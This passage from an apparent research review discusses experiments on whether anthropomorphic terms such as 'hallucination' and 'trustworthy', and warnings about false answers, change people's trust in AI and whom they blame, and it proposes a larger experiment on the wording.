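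Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 6 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are six times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes one. They treated values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. In the table, the effects come from rounded averages, and the Bayes factors are those in favour of no effect:

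| Outcome and scale | Effect, language models | Effect, recommendation systems | Bayes factor, language models | Bayes factor, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility (rank 1–3) | +0.06 | −0.08 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Developer's responsibility (rank 1–3) | −0.01 | +0.04 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| AI's responsibility (rank 1–3) | −0.06 | +0.04 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Loss of human control (five points) | +0.12 | −0.06 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
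| Replacement of workers (0–1) | +0.03 | −0.01 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing (five points) | −0.09 | +0.03 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Impact on society (five points) | 0.00 | +0.05 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

Judging from the reported p-values, none of these effects is larger than about 0.17 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. The strongest evidence of an effect came from a question about whether AI will match human teachers, where the Bayes factor for language models was 1.6 in favour of a difference, which is inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also found no outcome on which the wording clearly mattered more for one technology than for the other.

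The text about dangers did change some opinions. Its readers' ratings of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor of 37). The text may also have made them more worried about losing control of AI, but Hou and colleagues' test of this was inconclusive. Agreement with the statements about control fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme, but it fell by only 0.14 points in this group, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the others.

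### How strong is the evidence of no effect?

The responsibility questions are the most relevant to the argument about blame, because several of them concerned false output. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. On average, every group ranked the user most responsible and the AI least, both before and after reading.

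But the text about dangers didn't clearly change these rankings either, so the experiment hasn't shown that one reading session can change whom people blame. This makes the lack of an effect from human terms less informative.

The Bayes factors also depend on how large the researchers expected any effect to be. Hou and colleagues treated one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. Even the alarming text moved opinions about AI's impact by less than that. They repeated the analysis with an expected effect half as large and described the results as generally consistent. In the repeat analysis, no outcome favoured an effect, but the number with at least moderate evidence of no effect fell from 7 of 13 to 2 of 13 for language models, and from 10 to 3 for recommendation systems. The study is good evidence against large immediate effects but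 weak evidence against small ones, as Hou and colleagues partly acknowledge.

The plainer texts still used the human terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so the experiment compared texts with many human terms to texts with fewer. Hou and colleagues give "hallucination" as an example in their introduction, but the word appears in none of the texts that participants read.

They also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, to see whether reading human terms led people to use them. For the articles about language models, they found strong evidence that the wording did not affect how many human terms participants used (a Bayes factor of 18).

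### Choosing between products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested trust instead. Bender, who objects to human terms for AI, is a co-author. Across two studies, 954 participants read short pitches for eight pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advice systems or two kinds of drone. In each pair, one pitch, chosen at random, used human terms and the other avoided them. Participants chose which product they would trust for themselves, which would give better output for users in general, or both.

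They chose the product with the human terms 51% of the time on both questions, which was not significantly different from an even split.

People did prefer the human version of some products, but this seems to depend more on the product than on the type of human term. In the first study, the pitches for recommendation systems and personal assistants described the software as thinking or knowing, and 56.5% of choices about personal trust went to the human version. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used those words for tutoring and shopping products instead, and the preference disappeared (49.8%). They described the recommendation systems and assistants with words for independent action, and people still preferred the human version, by 55% to 45%.

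For drones, the first study found the opposite, with 43% choosing the human version. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Five of the 32 comparisons for individual product pairs were statistically significant, though one or two would be expected even if wording never mattered.

Participants' comments showed that technically careful substitutes for human terms can also mislead. Inie and colleagues had replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks" in one pitch and "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching" in another, and some participants took the plainer wording to mean that the product wasn't AI. One trusted a legal system more because "this one doesn't use neural networks". Such misunderstandings are a reason to test the alternatives to "hallucination" as well.

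Participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and several wrote that they picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. The experiment measured which product people preferred, so human terms could have raised or lowered trust in both products without the researchers noticing.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, came closer to testing a single word. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked about three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers. Some philosophers object to "trustworthy" because trust implies that the machine has goodwill, while reliability only requires it to perform consistently.

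The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI (3.50 for "trustworthy", 3.52 for "reliable"), how accountable they held it (3.47 and 3.53) or how confident they felt about driving with it (3.42 and 3.50). Overall acceptance of the technology didn't differ significantly either.

Two of eight more specific questions did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that it would be easy to learn to use and that such technologies "care about our well-being". The first result was barely significant (p = 0.048), which is weak evidence when there are eight questions. The second was much clearer (p = 0.003), but the guidelines may explain it rather than the label, because the "trustworthy" group also read in them that such AI "should care about ethical norms".

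The question about well-being was also the only one in the three experiments that clearly measured a belief about the AI's mind. Hou and colleagues asked participants about jobs, safety and blame, but not whether they thought language models perceive, believe or intend anything. Critics expect "hallucination" to encourage those beliefs. The word could mislead readers about how a chatbot works without changing their views on whether AI will replace teachers.

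Presenting language models as companions can change which mental capacities people attribute to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with 470 people that used brief videos to present the models in different ways. But calling a model a companion also tells people what it is for, so this is a bigger change than replacing one verb with another.

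### Warnings about false answers

Telling people that an answer may be wrong has a clearer effect. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. A third of the answers were true. The researchers had told the model to add subtle inventions to another third and obvious ones to the rest. For a question about the sun's colour in space, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet, and the obvious one was neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

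About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers without making people more suspicious of true ones, but the effect was small. Even with the warning, people rated the subtly false answers slightly above the middle of the scale and recognised only 32% of them as inaccurate, compared with 25% without it. The warning also led people to click "dislike" more often on false answers, but had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared them.

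Nahar and colleagues called the false answers hallucinations in their paper, but the warning didn't use the word. The experiment compared a warning with no warning, so it can't show whether "may hallucinate" would work better or worse than "may contain inaccurate information".

The wording of an AI system's answers can also affect how much people trust it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, even though such phrases make software sound more human. Unlike a general term such as "hallucination", these phrases also gave participants information about the particular answer.

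### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare how readers respond to "hallucination", "error", "confabulation" and "bullshit", although one may have appeared in a medical or psychology journal. Pantsar and Fabry compare three of these words, but only through argument.

The existing experiments can't fill the gap. The three experiments on human terms for AI each involved a single session with paid online volunteers and recorded opinions or hypothetical choices, not what people did with a chatbot's answers. Someone who sees "hallucination" in the news every week for years might respond differently. Experience with chatbots could also matter more than the word. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) surveyed people's reactions to hallucinations and found that 49% of participants said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31%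 a significant loss.

Researchers could test the effect of wording directly with a news report like the Air Canada case, in which a chatbot gives a customer a false refund policy. Participants would all read the same report, except that an expert in it would call the answer "a hallucination", "a confabulation", "bullshit" or "an error". Half the reports should also define the term, since many people won't know what "confabulation" means. Researchers could separately vary whether the report says "the chatbot" or "the airline, through its chatbot", because naming the company may affect blame more than the word for the error does.

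Participants would then use a real chatbot to answer questions, with some false answers planted among the true ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts the outcomes of earlier experiments into scepticism, verification and reliance. This experiment could measure all three by recording whether people doubt an answer, check it and act on it. Afterwards, participants could divide the customer's compensation between the airline and the chatbot's developer, and say whether the chatbot perceived, believed or intended anything. Questions about patients who hallucinate or confabulate would test the objection about stigma.

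The experiment would need about 1,570 people per word, or nearly 6,300 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two words at the usual 5% significance level. Hou and colleagues had 162 to 175 people for each version of the language-model articles, enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers should measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. If "hallucination" fuels hype in some readers and fear in others, as Marwala predicts, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

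Finally, researchers should count how often people reject true answers as well as false ones. If a word made people reject both equally often, it would have made them more suspicious of chatbots but no better at spotting errors.
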